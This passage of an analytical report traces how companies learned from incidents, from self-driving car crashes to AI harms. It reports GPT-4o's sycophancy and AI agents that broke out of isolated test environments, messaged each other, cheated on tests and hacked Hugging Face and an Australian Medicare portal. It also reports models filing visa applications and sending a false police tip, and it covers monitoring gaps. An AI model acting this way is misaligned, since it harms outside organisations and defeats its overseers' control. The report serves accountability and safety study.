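The average driver is also a low standard. Alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, but in a far smaller share of journeys. A sober driver who switched to a car 10 percent safer than average might well be worse off. Total deaths would still fall if enough drunk drivers switched too, but some of the people killed would have been safer without the change. RAND's comparison uses the total number of deaths and leaves out who dies, so it has the weakness that Hansson found in cost-benefit analysis.

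### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

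According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, Uber's self-driving SUV was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

Uber relied on a human operator to prevent such a crash. She had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

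The crash is weak evidence that some failures appear only in use. People cross roads in the wrong place every day. Uber could have found this fault on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle, but it lacked a process for asking what could go wrong.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB then called for a federal review of automated test vehicles before they go on public roads. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was still saying in December 2025 that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

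### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its business over a crash that a human driver started. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

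Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played the video for officials in several meetings but did not point out what happened after the car first stopped, and connection problems seem to have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

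Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

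Cruise recalled 950 cars and fixed their software within weeks of the crash. It could do so because it had a recording of everything the car that crashed did. Regulators depended on Cruise for that recording, so they could learn from the crash only as quickly as Cruise was willing to explain it.

### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because of the Standing General Order it had issued in June 2021. The order obliges companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a more limited driver-assistance system, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Originally, companies had one day to report a serious crash and reported minor crashes of driverless cars once a month.

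An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the reporting rules. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and don't have to report minor ones that cause no more than $1,000 of damage. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Waymo notes that NHTSA also dropped the reporting form's zip code field, which helps researchers compare a crash with others nearby, but restored it that September.

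The change makes it harder to compare the number of minor crashes before and after June 2025. It matters less for injuries, because companies must still report them. Cruise's report was incomplete even with a one-day deadline.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes for the 271.3 million miles. The intervals are approximate 95 percent ranges calculated from those counts, with the human figure treated as exact.

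| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The pedestrian figures matter most here, because pedestrians are the bystanders. Human drivers would probably have injured pedestrians in about 86 more crashes than the self-driving cars did over the same distance. On Hansson's test, that is a good argument that the arrangement works to pedestrians' advantage, although nobody had the evidence for it when the first cars went out.

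Waymo's own researchers did most of this work and have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that this study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

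*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types reported by all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024 with the mix among human drivers. Because it doesn't use any company's mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

The size of the reduction in crashes depends partly on the comparison. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

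A stricter comparison uses only newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), they found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for the newest human-driven cars, and 92 percent fewer than for human-driven cars overall. Another possible standard is people who drive for a living. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study by university researchers and Cruise's owner, General Motors, of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving.

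These comparisons exclude freeways, and analysts cautioned in Quartz (2026) that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The cities where Waymo operates also get little snow.

The results also don't show that the cars became much safer through experience. Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for the average driver after 7.1 million miles, and 82 percent fewer after 271.3 million. Waymo moved into new cities and adjusted its comparison in the meantime, which could hide a real improvement. But the cars were already much safer than the average driver at less than 3 percent of their present mileage, whereas the RAND argument concerns cars that are barely safer than people.

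An average can also obscure whether a car was driven carefully enough before a particular crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and she suffered minor injuries. The company said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison assumes the human driver started at the same speed as the Waymo, but a careful driver might have been going slower. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was careful enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

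### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was still in the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars' software includes a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then acted as if they were blocking a school bus and drove on, though none hit anyone. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

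The repair was quick, but the fault also shows that a good record guarantees little about the next version of the software. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July, and an update caused the fault in September. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so the faulty version covered perhaps 17 million miles before the repair. That is enough distance to measure injuries but far too little to draw any conclusions about deaths.

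After the repair, Waymo's cars passed at least four more school buses in Austin by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case, on 12 January. The car stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

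So a car could still make the same mistake if a person gave it a wrong answer, even though Waymo had fixed how its software assessed blocking buses. The August release also can't explain every earlier case, because Atlanta's schools had been recording them since May.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations.

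In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and praised the district for reportedly reducing human drivers' violations from more than 10,000 a year. But he gave no violation rate for either group, and human drivers cover far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do.

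Waymo has accepted limits of this kind for other faults. In 2026, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a fix for software that could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones, NHTSA records show. Keeping cars off the road for a few hours each school day would have been a similar precaution, and it would have protected children who had no say in the risk.

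### What made learning possible

Waymo and its critics can argue about crash rates because both can count crashes and miles. But the federal order requires companies to report only the crashes. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily, and David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has said he hopes other companies will do the same. Requiring them to do so would add little work, since every operator already knows how far its cars drive.

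Self-driving cars had 183 injury crashes, while police records suggest that human drivers would have had about 1,000 over the same distance. The school-bus dispute is harder to settle because nobody has published comparable rates for human drivers and Waymo's cars.

Because crash reports were compulsory, it was an offence for Cruise to leave out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The reporting order was less useful when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, because it doesn't cover near misses. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, and much of the evidence came from cameras that schools had fitted to the buses. Without those cameras, Waymo would have known far more about the problem than anyone else.

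California could also stop Cruise without first winning a court case, because the company needed a permit to operate. In Texas, only the state could regulate driverless cars, so Austin's schools had no permit to withdraw and could only ask an operator to stop. A 2025 state law has since given the Texas motor vehicle department the power to suspend driverless operators.

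## What have AI companies learned from the harm their chatbots and agents did?

Chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of Waymo's published data on crashes and miles driven. Most of what the public knows about their failures comes from lawsuits, journalists and the companies themselves. For each case, we can still ask how long the fault went unnoticed, who found it, whom the company told, what it changed, and whether the problem came back.

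### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, three days later, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few industries could withdraw a faulty product from so many people so quickly.

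OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

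Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and now calls that the wrong decision.

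OpenAI had first run a small trial, as supporters of staged release recommend, but the results were misleading. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and part of the problem was that the model had learned to please them. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have found the same approval. People inside the company gave the best warning before the launch, so the episode is weaker support for learning from the public than it first appears.

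OpenAI promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. The programmer Simon Willison found the company's first statement thin but compared its second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). Because the second statement explains how the problem arose, other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake.

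Chatbots remained sycophantic. Developers that know about this fault still have a commercial reason to leave some of it in place, because many users like it. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

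### The deaths of young users

OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 account that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Three weeks earlier, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after using ChatGPT for months. He died before OpenAI released the April update that it later withdrew, so he had used an earlier version.

An earlier case involved Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to get him help when he talked about killing himself.

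In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had caused his death. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The families may have received something from the settlements, but no court will determine what happened.

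Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's automatic filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one stepped in. That November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had shown signs of risk for years and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

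Both sides' figures could be correct, since a system could recommend a helpline 100 times and still say terrible things in between. If the 377 flags are real, OpenAI's software detected the danger but its procedures triggered no response. In both cases the families, not the companies, brought the problem to public attention, after reading what was left on their sons' devices.

The companies made their main changes after the lawsuits. Character.AI announced new protections for minors in the week Garcia sued and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later.

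Most of the evidence on whether these safeguards work is discouraging. In September 2025, two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used Character.AI through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, almost a year after the first new protections. The groups campaign for stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but the number is high enough that a narrower definition would probably still show a serious problem. Two months later, Character.AI gave up on making open-ended chats safe for minors and barred minors from them.

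Tests disagree on whether ChatGPT has become safer. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53 percent of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 43 percent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the underlying model and not ChatGPT, which has extra protections. The test also predated the October update. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tried ChatGPT's parental controls as a parent would and got around them in about five minutes.

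None of these tests can show whether fewer young people are dying. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The 9 percent failure rate from OpenAI's test can't tell us how often its safeguards fail these users, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. But with so many people at risk, even a very low failure rate could do a lot of harm, and so could a safeguard that made people stop talking altogether. Finding out whether fewer young people are dying would require following users over time, with their permission, and comparing what happened to them.

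Chatbot companies sometimes fail to protect bystanders. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account whose owner had described gun violence to ChatGPT. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet the company's threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its rules for contacting the police and said that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* mentions that the province has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody can know whether a report would have stopped the shooting, but the company had a warning eight months earlier that the people in danger had no way of seeing.

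### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, the failures that drew the most attention involved agents. The most serious one began at OpenAI, during tests of how well its models could hack into software set up for the purpose. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and on 11 July they began hacking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test.

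OpenAI had a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. When this behavior caused a system failure in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know what that team had seen. They closed the security gaps they knew about and restarted the tests, but the company didn't ask why the agents kept behaving this way. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system, agents were online and exchanging messages again.

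The near miss came weeks before the disaster, as it did with the United Airlines crew at Dulles, but this time the warning only had to reach other people at OpenAI rather than another company.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible for it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

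OpenAI's explanation includes several findings that other developers could use. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents that couldn't succeed by legitimate means seldom gave up. OpenAI also found signs that its training had rewarded similar cheating, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

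The same company's agents had already entered an Australian government website in June. An agent researching spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Its staff searched past runs, recorded the incident by 12 August, and emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

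The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but not all of it. Like OpenAI, the agency's head of information security preferred discretion, and planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

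The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were less serious but are informative about detection. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice government form, couldn't load it, and found the real one on a US State Department website. Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications in all, none of which the State Department processed. In another test, a model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before a detective could spend time on it.

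| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | Days from event to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | 10 |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 |
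| Anthropic models file visa applications | One in May and 19 in August 2026, by most accounts | Date not given, but probably in a review that began in July | 8 October | At least 38 for the August applications |

Accounts differ on when the visa applications were filed. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) put all 20 in the same year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean they went unreported for more than a year.

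In the two slowest cases with full dates, finding the incident took longer than reporting it. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to send an email. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the combined delay unacceptable, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports. A better search could have found each incident sooner. The reporting delays are harder to excuse, because the companies already knew about the incidents and hadn't told the people affected.

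In 2026, laboratory tests exposed the Australian agency and the Philadelphia police to risk, though neither knew about the tests. The earlier worked example assumed that such tests put nobody outside the laboratory at risk. Testing an agent for longer before release is therefore a safer way to learn only if the developer can contain the tests.

### One company's report, another company's search

The best evidence that AI companies can learn from each other comes from the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. It also encouraged other developers to review their own tests, so in this respect the AI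 companies did better than the airlines of 1974.

That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and it missed a fourth break-in from January 2026. Anthropic found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that was to investigate the incidents independently (SecurityWeek, 2026). Preparing for an outside investigation therefore exposed a gap before the investigators had found anything. Anthropic says further analysis turned up no more cases as serious. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the first one (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

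Anthropic's search initially focused on the most serious incidents. The company later looked for milder ones, including in tests where models were allowed to use the internet, which is how it found most of the cases it disclosed in October. The number of known incidents rose partly because the company looked in more places. A developer that searched only its cybersecurity tests could truthfully have reported far fewer.

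Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company's precautions missed more fully than most corporate accounts do. Anthropic monitored some risky tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it paid too little attention to tests run by outside partners. In training, automatic monitors flagged faulty exercises that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

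Anthropic also tested its explanation with an experiment. It trained a model on 80 exercises known to reward cheating, then put the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The company's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment is more convincing than a list of new precautions, because the result could have contradicted Anthropic's theory. It also put nobody outside the company in danger, since another AI model simulated everything the trained model tried to do. But Anthropic designed the experiment, chose the exercises and judged the result, so other researchers would need to repeat it.

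The August changes didn't cover everything. If most accounts of the dates are right, Anthropic's models were still filing visa applications that month, and the process that produced the false police tip seems to have kept running until 28 September. Anthropic had cut off live internet access only for its riskiest tests, the kind that had already gone wrong. Some months later, after the October cases, it cut off access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

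### Counting incidents from the news

Several organisations collect AI incidents from many companies, which could in principle show whether the industry is improving. Anyone can submit cases to the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Its purpose, according to the title of a 2021 paper by Sean McGregor, is "Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures". By 13 October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 new incidents in the database for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers cases from the news and has recorded hundreds in a single month.

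The two counts are so far apart that they can't both be a simple measure of harm. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of those harms somebody reports, so the database alone can't show whether using AI became more or less dangerous. Suppose that AI use doubled in the year when recorded incidents rose by 55 percent. If the press reported the same share of incidents as before, each use became about 22 percent less likely to cause harm. If the press reported only half as large a share, each use became 55 percent more likely to cause harm.

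In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper McGregor contributed to, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this problem to epidemics, when officials have to act on late and incomplete case counts. They adjust the counts for reporting delays, public attention and how much people use the technology. Experts then use the results to judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached. The phases start with no known cases, followed by rare cases, rapid spread, and routine harm with or without effective controls, and end with harm that is rare because the controls work.

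Abraham and colleagues could check their method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their test cars drive. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. It had none in 57 percent of the months, and incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models couldn't determine the phase reliably from such data without expert judgement. For fraud using deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images, they had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated use from the popularity of deepfake software on a website for programmers. This is a much weaker guide, since a criminal gang may download a program once and use it thousands of times.

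They also describe how easily such counts can mislead. In 2026, the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". People want to know how common these harms are, and an informal blog post was the best answer available.

The agent incidents show another limit of relying on the press. On 1 September 2026, no news-based database could have included the Medicare breach, the visa applications or the false police tip, although all three had probably happened. Only the developers could have found them. The chatbot deaths became public because grieving parents were willing to sue. Neither developers nor lawsuits are likely to reveal cases in which a chatbot gradually made someone more isolated.

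Court rulings are better evidence of repeated failures than news reports. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT, and the story was reported worldwide. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected more than 1,000 court decisions about material that AI had made up. Lawyers now use AI far more, and judges have learned to check, so the total doesn't prove that the error has become more common per document. But every lawyer who filed an invented case after 2023 repeated a well-publicised mistake, so publicity isn't enough to prevent repetition, even in a profession that can punish its members.

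### How good is the evidence of improvement?

The developers' claim that incidents led to improvements is partly true. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days and described the cause in useful detail. Its report on Hugging Face led a competitor to discover break-ins of its own. OpenAI also measured the effect of some of its remedies. In one test, a model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls were in place.

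That figure also shows that little of the lesson was new. OpenAI already used those controls for its customers but left them off in the tests. It already had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, and calculated that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also had monitoring but didn't apply enough of it to its tests. As with Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, the companies mostly learned to take precautions they could have taken earlier. This weakens the argument that outsiders had to bear the risk for the sake of knowledge.

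For the most part, the companies also decided what the public would learn and when. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, other AI executives were demanding more detail (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report, supervised by a committee of its own board, but gave no date. When the report came out on 26 August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent one on the models' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. This was a considerable improvement on a company investigating itself, but according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

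In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour, with six cases. The Medicare breach didn't appear to be among them, although the company had known about it for at least a month and had emailed the agency six days before. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting outsiders go through a slower process. A company can reasonably keep a weakness from the public until its owner has fixed it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. Australia's prime minister said that Altman had admitted the company's procedures weren't good enough in this case.

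Government inspectors can be a useful check on AI developers, but developers can usually refuse them access. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The next month, the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given the institute its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. A day later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Nothing published shows that the institute's finding influenced Anthropic's decision not to share the newer model. But an inspector whose access depends on the developer has a reason to be careful about what it reports.

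The companies disclosed some incidents that they could have hidden. The Philadelphia police would probably never have connected a message in a spam folder with an AI company, and nobody else knew about Anthropic's January break-in. Both companies have given lawyers and regulators material to use against them. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, can be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

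This candour can also make the companies that search hardest look the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long lists of things their models did wrong. A developer that has never searched its transcripts has nothing to publish, so the press and the incident databases cannot distinguish it from one whose models behaved well. In most of these incidents, the people affected found out because a developer decided to look and then to tell them, whether or not the law required it to report.

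## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and which escape?

No federal law in the United States generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that sees such behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it also leads to an event that another law covers. Publicly traded companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

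Breach laws like these usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, as Australia's does. But the organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal 84 days before OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for the portal. Laws written for AI put the duty on the developer, who is more likely to know, but they differ a lot in what the developer has to report.

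### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell a national authority about any "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else on the list. But the July 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 73 will apply to little until December 2027.

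The other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a narrower term than it sounds. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or by the developer losing control of the model. The only incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm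 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the state adopted California's definition in place of an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York gives developers less time than California does. They must report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident happened, so they can't wait for an investigation to end (National Law Review). The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue under the Act but keep their other legal rights.

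### What Washington has asked for

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's new name for AI. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications, the force said AI companies must report incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

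The force called reporting a national-security duty rather than a voluntary step, but it didn't say how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In its statement, the force also demanded that companies cooperate with the people and institutions affected, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports.

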